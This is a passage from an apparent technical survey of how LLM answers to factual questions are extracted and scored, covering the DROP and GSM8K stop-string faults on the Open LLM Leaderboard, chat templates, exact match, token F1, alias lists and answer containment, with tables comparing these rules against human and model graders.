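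The harness also changes. Version 0.4.0 had a bug that sometimes cut outputs off too early, which EleutherAI fixed in version 0.4.1. Before releasing 0.4.0, developers had also fixed the TriviaQA task and raised its version number. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* tells developers to raise a task's version number after any breaking change, so a harness score should be reported with both the task version and the harness version.

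### DROP on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The best-documented extraction failure happened in November 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available models, had just added a benchmark called DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked such models. DROP's questions are about a passage and require steps such as counting, sorting or subtraction, so many answers are numbers. In the launch post, *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), clefourrier warned that many models struggled with DROP.

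Hugging Face staff reported in their post *Open LLM Leaderboard* that the overwhelming majority of models had F1 scores below 10 out of 100, including models that did well on other benchmarks. Much of the problem was in the scoring program, which used a full stop as the stop string. It cut an answer of 12.25 to "12", and so none of the five models they examined closely got any decimal answers right.

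Whole numbers had the opposite problem. A model that followed the format of the demonstrations wrote the number without a full stop, so its output continued into an invented passage until the end of that passage's first sentence. In a reply to clefourrier, a user showed that Mistral 7B had correctly answered "10" and then begun a new passage about a basketball team, and all of this text was counted as its answer. Models that were better at copying the format could therefore score lower.

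Normalisation made this worse. The program converted numbers to a standard decimal form, so a reference answer of 10 became 10.0. But it didn't split the output at line breaks, so in Hugging Face's example it treated "10", the line break and "Passage:" as one item, which was not a number, and left it unconverted. A later step separated the words, but the model's "10" didn't match the reference's "10.0", so F1 was zero. Even if the two had matched, the six other words the program counted would have limited F1 to 0.25.

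The staff cut the saved outputs at the first line break and rescored them. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks. But rescoring could not restore the digits missing from decimals, because the models had never generated them. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. The harness had also followed DROP's official code very closely, so the benchmark needed a new scoring program. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until one was available.

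A similar fault affected GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on the same leaderboard. One of its stop strings was a colon, which models often write in the middle of a calculation. In an example on Hugging Face, the output broke off at "we add the three speeds and divide by 3:", just before the correct answer. ArkaAbacus, in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, reported the effect of removing the colon on two models:

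| Model | With the colon as a stop string | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 85.8% | 90.9% |
| Smaug-Llama-3-70B | 67.8% | 88.9% |

Hugging Face already knew about the problem. It had frozen its version of the harness so that it tested every model in the same way, and argued that this should make the overall ranking fair. These figures are evidence against that argument, at least for GSM8K. The gap between the two models was 18 points with the colon and 2 points without it, so most of the apparent difference came from how often each model wrote a colon.

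The leaderboard also had trouble with mathematics. Hugging Face announced in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) that it had re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted, using a new program to check their answers.

### Chat templates

Instruction-tuned models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. A chat template is the code that puts these markers around a prompt. Without the template, the model may behave more like a base model and keep writing after its answer. The template makes the model more likely to stop by itself but also more likely to reply in a full sentence, so using it can change which extraction method works.

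EleutherAI advises users to check the template when an instruction-tuned model does worse than expected. Applying it doesn't always help, though. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 freely available models on 3,300 quiz questions in six languages, with no demonstrations. They ran 27 of the models again with chat templates. These are some of the results in English:

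| Model | Accuracy without template | Accuracy with template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Apertus-70B | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Gaperon-8B | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Qwen-3.5-27B scored 5 points higher than Olmo-3.1-32B without templates and 17 points lower with them. With 3,300 questions, chance alone would rarely move a score by more than 2 points. These changes are almost invisible in the average English accuracy of the 27 models in both tests, which was about 0.52 without templates and 0.53 with them.

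Extraction cannot explain any of this, because the models didn't write answers. Each question had four options, and the program chose the one the model gave the highest probability. The template must have changed those probabilities. One possible reason for Qwen's drop is that its template prepares the model to write out its reasoning first, which would make an immediate answer unlikely. In a test with written answers, any such effect would add to the effects on length and wording.

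### Removing the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its trace. The trace normally ends with a special marker, so a program can delete everything up to that point and extract the answer from the rest. EleutherAI added a setting for this to its harness in July 2025. The user has to specify the marker, since it differs between models.

If the reasoning trace stays in the output, the methods designed for base models fail badly. Keeping only the first line returns the opening of the trace, perhaps "The question asks about a painting". Using a line break as a stop string is worse, because it can end generation before the model reaches its answer. Containment can instead mark a wrong answer correct, since a trace that mentions several artists may include the right one by chance.

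The limit on output length also matters more for these models. A limit of 24 or 400 tokens, as in the studies mentioned earlier, may be enough for a short answer but can cut off a trace. The output then has no end marker, and depending on the program, the unfinished trace may be scored as the answer or there may be nothing to score. An evaluator should count these cases separately, because wrong answers and unfinished ones need different fixes.

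### How to spot an extraction fault

The most useful check is to read some raw outputs next to the extracted answers, including several that the program marked wrong. Reading twenty or thirty would have been enough to reveal the invented passages in the DROP outputs. Reading the exact prompt, with any template applied, also helps, and EleutherAI's harness can print it for the first few questions.

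The evaluator can then count how many extracted answers are empty and how many outputs reached the length limit. A user trying to reproduce leaderboard scores on Hugging Face found blank outputs where the leaderboard had text. The user's DROP score also fell from 0.206 to 0.146 when the program processed eight questions at a time instead of two. Records of why each output ended make such problems easier to find. A results file from Stanford NLP includes the shares of outputs that ended at a stop string, with the model's own end-of-text token, or for unknown reasons.

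Breaking scores down by type of answer can expose faults that don't show in the average. A score of exactly zero on decimals, or on dates with a comma, suggests a fault in the extraction program more than in the model. Running the reference answers through the extraction program is an even simpler test, since it doesn't need a model. If "July 4, 1776" comes out as "July 4", a model can answer that question perfectly and still be marked wrong.

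Finally, the evaluator should compare the lengths of the extracted answers across conditions. Suppose the reference answers average two words, while the extracted answers average two with demonstrations and eleven without. Extra words then probably account for much of any gap in exact match between the two conditions, and the evaluator should fix the extraction and rescore the saved outputs before drawing conclusions about what the model knows.

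## How exact match works and what it rejects

After a program extracts an answer, exact match scores it by checking whether its text string matches a reference answer. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, reviewed ten datasets of short questions released between 2013 and 2019, and six of them use exact match together with token F1.

### From two strings to a score

Most programs follow the procedure of SQuAD, the Wikipedia reading-comprehension benchmark, which Joshi and colleagues also adopted for TriviaQA. The program normalises the answer and the references, which removes differences in capitals, punctuation, articles and spacing. It then compares the answer with each reference, keeps the highest mark and averages the marks over all questions. If n(x) is the normalised form of x, the mark for comparing an answer a with a reference r is

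EM(a, r) = 1 if n(a) = n(r), and 0 otherwise.

Token F1 changes only the comparison. Let |a| and |r| be the numbers of words in the normalised answer and reference, and let c be the number of words they share, where a repeated word counts as often as it occurs in both. Precision is then c / |a|, recall is c / |r|, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (|a| + |r|).

This form is easy to use by hand, and it shows that every extra word in the answer lowers the mark.

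Small choices in normalisation can determine whether two answers match. Deleting punctuation turns "J. R. R. Tolkien" into "j r r tolkien" but "J.R.R. Tolkien" into "jrr tolkien", so the two spellings don't match. Replacing punctuation with spaces would make them equal. Normalisation can also make different answers match. Deleting the full stop turns "1.5" into "15", and "vitamin A" becomes "vitamin" because the "A" is removed as if it were an article. The procedure doesn't remove accents, expand abbreviations or treat "2" and "two" as the same answer.

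"Exact match" can mean a comparison without any normalisation. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Franceschi and colleagues, 2024) describes an Amazon program in which "exact match" compares the raw strings, while "quasi-exact match" first removes articles and punctuation. The program offers both because punctuation can matter in other kinds of output, such as computer code.

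### Seven answers to one question

Suppose the question is who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, and the only reference answer is "Charles Darwin". The table shows the marks for seven possible outputs.

| Output | Right in sense? | Exact match | Shared words / words in answer | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Darwin | Yes | 1 | 2 / 2 | 1.00 |
| charles darwin. | Yes | 1 | 2 / 2 | 1.00 |
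| Darwin | Yes | 0 | 1 / 1 | 0.67 |
| It was written by Charles Darwin. | Yes | 0 | 2 / 6 | 0.50 |
| Charles Darwin or Alfred Russel Wallace | No | 0 | 2 / 6 | 0.50 |
| Not Charles Darwin but Alfred Russel Wallace | No | 0 | 2 / 7 | 0.44 |
| Alfred Russel Wallace | No | 0 | 0 / 3 | 0.00 |

Four of the seven are right, or 57.1%, but exact match accepts only two, or 28.6%. It makes no mistakes in the other direction.

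The average F1 of 58.7% looks much better only because two kinds of error nearly cancel. Under F1, the right answers lose 0.83 marks and the wrong ones gain 0.94. The correct full sentence gets the same mark as the answer that names two possible people, and the output that denies Darwin wrote the book gets almost as much.

F1 ignores the order of the words and how much each word matters. If the reference is "George W. Bush", the answer "George H. W. Bush" shares three words with it and scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or 0.86, even though it names a different president. F1 is more useful for finding nearly correct answers than for counting correct ones.

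Precision and recall are sometimes more informative separately than combined in F1. Schwöbel and colleagues tested seven anonymised models on 100 questions from each of three datasets, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Three of the models had high recall but scored much lower on the other measures. The researchers read the outputs and found non-standard answers that a person would probably have rejected. They could have seen from F1 alone that something was wrong with these models, but not that the outputs usually contained the reference words among many others.

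A longer reference list would fix some of the errors in the table. If the list also contained "Darwin", the third output would match and exact match would accept three of the seven outputs. Even a list with every name for Darwin would still reject the full sentence, because there are too many possible sentences that mention him to list them all.

### Why reference lists have gaps

In Natural Questions, the reference answers are text that annotators highlighted on Wikipedia pages. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) point out in *What's in a Name?* that one annotator might highlight "Lenin" and another "Chairman Lenin", but no one asked them to list all of Lenin's names. For a question about who runs Apple, the reference was "Timothy Donald Cook". A system that answered "Tim Cook" got no credit, the same score as for a wrong answer such as "Tim Apple".

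Many of the questions also have more than one right answer. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid people to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from the open version of Natural Questions. In the test portion, 56% had at least two answers and 16% had four or more. One was when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its release in cinemas on 16 November. If the reference list has only one of these dates, a model that gives the other scores zero under exact match, and 0.67 under F1 because the month and year agree.

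Other questions have answers that change over time. In the same collection, a question about when the new season of *Family Guy* comes out has answers from 2015, 2016 and 2017. A model that learned about a later season would give an answer that no annotator could have listed.

The five people who annotated each test question in Natural Questions often disagreed. Min, Michael and colleagues compared their answers in pairs and found that they matched exactly only 49.2% of the time. If one annotator's answers were the only references, another annotator would score about 49% under exact match. The benchmark accepts all the annotators' answers, which raises the score a careful person could get, but five people can still miss a valid reading. Even workers told to find every answer often gave different sets.

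Schwöbel and colleagues give the example of a question about who lives in the imperial palace in Tokyo. The reference answer is "the Imperial Family", so exact match would reject "the Emperor of Japan". They think most questions in their datasets have unambiguous answers, such as a country or a person's name. That is plausible for TriviaQA, but the AmbigQA figures make it doubtful for Natural Questions.

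For some questions, no list of accepted answers could be complete. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) introduces a dataset that includes questions with unlimited valid answers and stores one representative answer for each. One answer is enough for the paper's purpose of detecting ambiguous questions, but exact match against it would reject nearly every valid answer.

TriviaQA avoids many of these gaps by automatically collecting alternative names for its answers. In a sample of 200 answers, Joshi and colleagues found that 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles. For these answers, the benchmark also accepts the aliases Wikipedia provides. For numbers and free text it accepts only one form, so a model that answers "9 km" where the reference is "9 kilometres" gets no credit. Joshi and colleagues also checked 100 answers that the scoring program had marked wrong. Three were valid but missing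 from the list of accepted answers, and another 12 were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars".

### Adding aliases to the list

Si and colleagues measured how much a longer list of reference answers changes the score of a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and selects an answer from them. They kept the system and its answers the same. For Natural Questions and SQuAD, they looked up each reference answer in the database Freebase and added its other names. For TriviaQA, they compared the original single answer with the Wikipedia aliases that come with the benchmark.

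| Benchmark | Exact match, original answers | Exact match, with aliases | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 49.9 | 54.7 | 4.8 |
| Natural Questions | 34.9 | 36.4 | 1.5 |
| SQuAD | 18.9 | 19.6 | 0.7 |

The gain was largest on TriviaQA because most of its answers are names of people, places and things. In Natural Questions, aliases increased the number of accepted answers per question from fewer than two to about 13, but the score rose by only 1.5 points. Aliases don't help when the system interprets the question differently or gives a date or description in different words.

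The score also depends on where the aliases come from. In another comparison on TriviaQA, a system scored 49.3% with single answers, 51.8% with aliases from Freebase and 54.1% with aliases from Wikipedia. Readers of a paper that reports "exact match on TriviaQA" need to know which list it used, because the choice changed this system's score by almost five points.

Si and colleagues note that adding answers can go too far, since a list of every possible string would give every system a perfect score. For each benchmark, they therefore read 50 answers that had changed from wrong to right. All 50 were correct on TriviaQA, 48 on Natural Questions and 47 on SQuAD. One answer they could not agree on was "Rufus" as the singer of "Tell Me Something Good". The reference was "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and Khan sang in the band Rufus.

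The alias lists contain some errors. Si and colleagues also used the aliases to find training passages, and checked 50 passages per benchmark that matched only through an alias. They judged six of the 50 TriviaQA matches wrong, five because the alias did not fit the question or named something else. Freebase also listed "France" as an alias of "Paris", which would make "France" a correct answer to a SQuAD question about a city in France. Such entries seem to have little effect on scores, because systems rarely give them as answers.

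### What people accept that exact match rejects

People have to read the answers to find out how many right ones exact match rejects in total, because aliases can't show this. In the 2020 EfficientQA competition, three raters judged every answer from eight systems as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect, and two of the three had to agree (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*). The questions were new but collected in the same way as Natural Questions, and each had up to five reference answers.

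The raters judged 13% of the answers that matched no reference to be definitely correct and another 17% to be possibly correct, often because the wording differed or the question could be read another way. The table shows six of the systems. Its last column gives each system's gain divided by the percentage of its answers that exact match rejected.

| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | Gain as a share of rejected answers |
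|---|---|---|---|
| FB Hybrid | 53.9 | 67.4 | 29% |
| MS UnitedQA | 54.0 | 65.8 | 26% |
| Ousia-Tohoku Soseki | 50.2 | 62.0 | 24% |
| UCLNLP-FB | 33.4 | 39.4 | 9% |
| NAVER RDR | 32.1 | 42.2 | 15% |
| UCLNLP-FB, smaller version | 26.8 | 32.5 | 8% |

(Most of these shares are above the overall 13%, perhaps because that figure counts an answer only once when several systems gave it.)

The better systems had a larger share of their rejected answers later accepted. A strong system makes fewer real mistakes, so marking errors account for more of its rejected answers. Current models have far more factual knowledge than these systems did, so an even larger share of their answers marked wrong on Natural Questions may be right.

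The raters also reversed two close results. MS UnitedQA led FB Hybrid by 0.1 points under exact match but trailed it by 1.6 under human judgement. UCLNLP-FB led NAVER RDR by 1.4 points under exact match but trailed it by 2.8 under human judgement. UCLNLP-FB answers a question by finding the most similar one in a database of question-answer pairs that includes the Natural Questions training set. Its answers were probably already in the benchmark's usual form, so exact match probably rejected fewer of its correct answers.

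Human judgement is also fallible. Pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct. For the question of who has the most Super Bowl rings, two of the three raters accepted Tom Brady as definitely correct, although two coaches have more. Even so, the rise of 10 points or more for most systems is too large to be explained by a few generous raters.

### Longer answers get lower marks

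The EfficientQA systems gave short answers. Models trained for conversation often write more, and exact match penalises any extra word that normalisation doesn't remove. Token F1 penalises it gradually. If an answer contains a reference of g words and w other words, then

F1 = 2g / (2g + w).

When the reference answer has two words and the model's answer contains both, one extra word lowers F1 to 0.80, four lower it to 0.50 and ten lower it to 0.29, even though the answer is equally correct in each case.

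*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the answer "The country is Sweden" an F1 of 0.40 against the reference "Sweden". All four words count, so recall is 1, precision is 1/4 and F1 is 2 / (4 + 1). The SQuAD procedure removes "the", which raises precision to 1/3 and F1 to 2 / (3 + 1), or 0.50.

Chen, Gu and colleagues also show the effect on the whole of LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long personal conversations. They gave GPT-4o-mini the full conversations and changed only the prompt that told it how to answer.

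| Answering prompt | Token F1 on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| Prompt from the SimpleMem paper | 18.7 |
| Prompt from the LoCoMo paper | 36.1 |
| Prompt asking for terse answers | 52.9 |

The researchers attribute the entire 34-point difference in F1 to verbosity. They report only F1 for the three prompts, so some of the difference could come from differences in accuracy. But verbosity alone could easily produce a gap this large. If every answer were right and every reference had two words, an F1 of 52.9 would correspond to about four extra words per answer, and an F1 of 18.7 to about 17.

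Asking for a short answer doesn't always solve the problem. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, told models with 1 to 12 billion parameters to give only the shortest correct answer. The questions were about invented events, and most prompts included up to five documents that supported the answer. A larger model compared each of the 171,228 answers with the reference.

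This grader accepted every answer that passed exact match. It also accepted some that failed, and these made up 32.0% of all answers. No model in the main comparison got more than 87.8% right, so exact match probably rejected more than a third of the answers the grader accepted.

The absence of false positives is weaker evidence than it looks. The grader had instructions to accept any answer that contained the reference, even with other information around it, so an answer identical to the reference could hardly fail. The same instructions probably added to the 32.0%, since they also allowed the grader to accept long answers that included the reference.

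As Ross and colleagues added documents to the prompt, the models' answers grew longer, and exact match and F1 gradually fell. Token recall, which extra words can't lower, held steady or rose. When the added documents came from different kinds of source, such as news and blogs, the grader found that the models got more questions right, but their exact match scores fell. The models whose answers lengthened most also had the largest drops in exact match. A researcher who looked only at exact match would have concluded that the extra documents made the models less accurate.

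### Long references and sudden jumps in ability

Longer references are also harder to match, because exact match requires every part to be right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L.

| Probability of each token (p) | One-token answer | Two-token answer | Five-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
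| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the exact-match score by 5 points on one-token answers and by 18 points on five-token answers. When per-token accuracy is low, it can rise a great deal while the score on five-token answers stays close to zero.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of measure may create the jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes their test on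 the GPT-3 family. Performance on longer answers rose sharply with model size when measured by accuracy, but smoothly when measured by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise contrasts sharp jumps in exact match with smooth improvement in the probabilities models give to individual tokens.

According to the survey, a smooth measure such as edit distance can give a high score to an answer that is far off. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 is only one edit away from the correct answer, but it is wrong by 7,000.

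*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a related objection to using the Brier score for multiple-choice questions. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. With four options and evenly spread right answers, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, even though neither model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The paper concludes that emergent abilities are real.

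A sudden rise in exact match doesn't prove that a model suddenly learned something, since gradual improvement on each token can also produce one. But exact match is still useful because someone who asks for a sum or a date usually needs all of it, and a measure that gives credit for getting most of the digits right doesn't reflect that need.

The effect is probably weaker in factual question answering than the table suggests, because the tokens of a name are not independent. A model that starts its answer to the Darwin question with "Charles" will almost certainly continue with "Darwin". The effect should be stronger for exact dates and long numbers, where each part is hard to predict from the one before it.

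### When exact match is a good choice

Exact match needs no second model to judge answers, so it takes almost no compute. Anyone with the saved outputs, the reference list and the normalisation code can reproduce the score years later. It also rarely accepts a wrong answer, and when it does, the cause is mainly a faulty reference, a doubtful alias or a normalisation error, such as "1.5" becoming "15".

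The EfficientQA results and the Ross study show that rejecting right answers lowers some models' scores more than others, which distorts comparisons between models. Exact match is therefore most reliable when the task fixes the form of the answer, leaving models little room to differ in wording or length.

*ReCoQA* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case. Its benchmark contains 29,270 questions about property in Chinese cities, which systems answer by consulting a database and map services. The answers are items such as numbers and place names, and an answer with several items counts as correct only if all of them match the reference. The researchers scored the same responses both by exact match and with a model grader.

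| Model | Exact match | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B A3B | 82.60 | 82.29 |
| GLM4.5-Air | 73.36 | 73.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.89 | 69.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.07 | 66.84 |

The scores differ by at most 0.31 points, or about nine questions in a test set of roughly 2,900. In the Ross study, where the models wrote their answers more freely, the difference was 32 points. Despite the similar scores in their own study, Zhang and colleagues found disagreements over individual answers when they read the judgements. The grader rejected correct lists because the items were in a different order, and accepted lists of places in reply to questions that asked how many there were. The researchers concluded that exact match was the more reliable measure for their benchmark.

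## Answer containment: what it adds and what it wrongly credits

Containment marks an answer correct if a reference answer appears anywhere in it. It accepts "It was written by Charles Darwin", which exact match rejects, but it also accepts wrong answers that include the reference.

### Versions of the rule

If n(x) is again the normalised form of x, the mark for an answer a and a reference r is

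C(a, r) = 1 if n(r) appears in n(a), and 0 otherwise.

An answer that passes exact match also passes containment under the same normalisation, so for a fixed set of extracted answers, the containment score is always at least as high as the exact-match score.

Papers use at least four versions of the rule, and each one makes its own mistakes.

| Version | When the answer counts | A wrong answer that passes |
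|---|---|---|
| Character substring | The reference appears as a run of characters, even inside a longer word. | "Romania" for "Oman" |
| Whole-word match | The reference appears as a run of complete words. | "New York" for "York" |
| First k words | The reference appears within the first k words of the output. | "York or Leeds" for "York" |
| Either direction | The answer includes the reference, or the reference includes the answer. | "November" for "4 November 2001" |

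Checking whether the answer contains the reference as a string of characters takes one line of code, but it does worst on short references. It credits "Somalia" when the reference is "Mali", and "1776" when the reference is "7". Checking for whole words prevents both errors.

Normalisation can also cause wrong credit. The standard procedure removes articles, so it reduces the name of the British band The The to an empty string. In most programming languages every string contains the empty string, so if the band is the reference, every answer would pass. If matching works in either direction, so that an answer also passes when the reference contains it, an empty answer would match every reference. *Beyond Math and Code* uses this two-way version and has a separate rule that gives empty answers zero.

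Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, accepted an answer that passed either containment or exact match. Their exact match can accept answers that containment rejects, because it also ignores the order of lists and small rounding differences. They treat the combined score as an upper limit on what string comparison can credit. It exceeded exact match by more when models wrote the answer themselves than when they wrote code to compute it, because models tended to add text around answers they wrote themselves.

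### From TREC to language models

Answer containment is older than language models. TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, added a question-answering track in 1999. Systems returned strings of at most 50 or 250 bytes, and human assessors decided whether each one contained the answer. The assessors rejected a string that listed several names without indicating which was the answer. Researchers later turned the assessors' decisions into text patterns so that a program could score new systems, but a pattern also matches a list of guesses that includes the right answer. In 2002 TREC began requiring exact answers, and assessors could mark a response as inexact if it included anything more.

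Retrieval researchers use the same test to measure whether a search system returns useful passages. They count the questions for which at least one of the top 20 or 100 passages includes a reference answer. But a passage can include the answer by chance. Any passage that mentions Sarajevo would count for the question about Zijah Sokolović's birthplace, even if it never mentions him.

Containment became a common way to score language models around 2023. The PopQA paper counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer. The Self-RAG paper, which trained a model to decide when to search and to criticise its own output, used the same rule for PopQA and TriviaQA, citing the PopQA paper and *Toolformer* as precedents. These studies compared models that had learned to answer in different styles, and exact match would have favoured the models with the shortest answers.

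*Toolformer* gives a more specific reason. It tested every model without demonstrations, so nothing in the prompt showed how long an answer should be. For its question-answering benchmarks it checked whether the first 20 words of the output contained the answer. For LAMA, where the model completes a statement with one missing word, it checked the first five.

### Two zero-shot scores for GPT-3

*Toolformer* and GPT-3's own paper both report zero-shot scores for the original GPT-3 on three benchmarks.

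| Benchmark | GPT-3 paper, exact match | *Toolformer*, answer in first 20 words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 22.6 | 8.0 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 65.9 | 1.6 |

The WebQuestions score doubles, while the TriviaQA score barely changes. If the scoring rule were the only difference, and containment made no mistakes, exact match would have accepted 50% of GPT-3's right answers on WebQuestions, 65% on Natural Questions and 98% on TriviaQA.

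The reference lists probably explain much of this pattern. TriviaQA's long lists mostly give different names for one answer, but the shorter lists in WebQuestions often give several different answers. For a question about the languages of Switzerland, the references might be "German", "French", "Italian" and "Romansh". A model that answers "German, French and Italian" fails exact match against all four but passes containment. Having to match database names probably adds to the gap. Natural Questions falls between TriviaQA and WebQuestions, with few references per question but many that are just a name or a date.

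The table does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because other parts of the protocol also differed. *Toolformer* put "Answer the following question:" before each question and added a question mark if one was missing, while Brown and colleagues used a "Q:" and "A:" format. The decoding methods also differed, and perhaps the TriviaQA questions did too, since *Toolformer* doesn't name the set it used. Any of these could easily account for a difference of 1.6 points. The 14.6-point difference on WebQuestions is harder to explain without the scoring rule, but measuring the rule's exact share would require scoring the same saved outputs both ways.

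Even when scored by containment, GPT-3's zero-shot answers on WebQuestions were 12.5 points below its few-shot answers scored by exact match. Some of this gap may come from knowledge that the model used only when given examples, and some may come from correct answers that containment also rejects, such as a surname where the reference gives the full name.

Mixing the two columns would produce false rankings. *Toolformer* also tested GPT-J, a model with about 6.7 billion parameters, which scored 18.5% on WebQuestions. The GPT-3 paper reports 14.4% for GPT-3, which is 26 times as large, but GPT-3 scored 10.5 points higher than GPT-J under the same protocol. *Toolformer*'s own model, which could search Wikipedia, scored 26.3%. That is 11.9 points above the figure in the GPT-3 paper, but 2.7 points below GPT-3's score under the same protocol.

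### The Darwin answers again

The seven answers to the question about *On the Origin of Species* show which scoring errors containment fixes and which it introduces. The reference is still "Charles Darwin". The table also includes matching in either direction and a version limited to the first three words.

| Output | Right in sense? | Containment | First three words | Either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
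| Charles Darwin | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| charles darwin. | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Darwin | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It was written by Charles Darwin. | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Charles Darwin or Alfred Russel Wallace | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not Charles Darwin but Alfred Russel Wallace | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alfred Russel Wallace | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 57.1% | 71.4% | 57.1% | 85.7% |

Containment accepts five answers, two of them wrong, and wrongly rejects "Darwin". That makes three errors, one more than exact match made on the same list. The list overstates the problem because it deliberately includes a hedge and a denial, which real models produce much less often.

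Limiting the match to three words gives the correct overall score only because the two right answers it rejects offset the two wrong ones it accepts. A limit of 20 words, as in *Toolformer*, would change nothing here. Matching in either direction would correctly accept "Darwin" but would also accept "Charles".

### How wrong answers pass

Containment ignores everything outside the matching words. A model can name two people without choosing between them, deny that the reference is the answer, or list a long series of candidates, and still get full credit. Questions that offer a choice are especially easy to pass, because a model could do so by repeating the question. If the question is whether the telephone or the telegraph came first, the answer "The telephone came before the telegraph" is wrong but gets credit because it includes "telegraph".

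The risk grows with length because each further sentence is another chance to mention the reference. Suppose every extra sentence in a wrong answer has a 2% chance of including it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n sentences does so is

1 − 0.98^n.

If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing the reference answer by accident, and sentences are independent, the chance of at least one accidental match is 18% for ten sentences and 64% for fifty. Real sentences aren't independent, and the chance depends heavily on the reference. "Michio Sugeno" will rarely turn up by accident, but "red", "no" or "1912" might. A reasoning trace can easily have fifty sentences, including the most likely alternatives that the model considers and rejects.

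The results of Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, show how large the effect can be. They scored the same answers by containment and with GPT-4o-mini as a model grader. These are some of their results on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article:

| Method | Containment | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 34.8 | 34.6 |
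| GPT-4o-mini with Self-Ask | 33.6 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with IRCoT | 49.2 | 11.4 |
| Marco-o1, a reasoning model | 44.2 | 18.4 |
| R1-Searcher, Qwen version | 63.6 | 65.0 |

Self-Ask has the model pose and answer its own follow-up questions, and IRCoT alternates written reasoning with searches. IRCoT scored more than 15 points higher than Self-Ask under containment but 36 points lower under the grader. At least 37.8% of IRCoT's answers must have passed containment but failed with the grader, which is more than three quarters of the answers that passed containment.

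The pattern across benchmarks suggests that containment credited wrong answers. Many questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA ask for a yes or no or a choice between two named things, and reasoning text can contain the right one by accident. On MuSiQue, a benchmark built from chains of facts, IRCoT scored 19.2% by containment and 21.4% with the grader. Some of the answers that passed containment but failed the grader may still have been right but buried in other text, since the grader's instructions asked for answers that "fully" matched the reference.

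An evaluator can prevent much of this by applying containment only to an extracted final answer. *Beyond Math and Code* asks its models to put the answer between tags and ignores their reasoning. Capping the number of words helps too, but only if the model gives its answer near the start.

### Comparison with human judgement

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct check of containment on ordinary factual questions in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. They collected answers from five systems, judged every answer themselves and released the results as a dataset called EVOUNA. They removed questions whose answers change over time or whose reference answers are badly faulty, leaving 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA.

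Their "lexical matching" scores come from two different rules. They used exact match for DPR+FiD, a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and writes a short answer. For the four language models, whose answers averaged 31 to 50 tokens, they accepted any answer that contained a reference answer.

| System | Rule | Natural Questions: rule / people | TriviaQA: rule / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD | Exact match | 59.2 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 81.5 |
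| GPT-3.5 | Containment | 50.7 / 65.5 | 71.0 / 78.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Containment | 57.9 / 73.0 | 76.7 / 84.5 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | Containment | 61.8 / 78.8 | 82.1 / 90.2 |
| Bing Chat | Containment | 65.4 / 79.9 | 81.6 / 89.6 |

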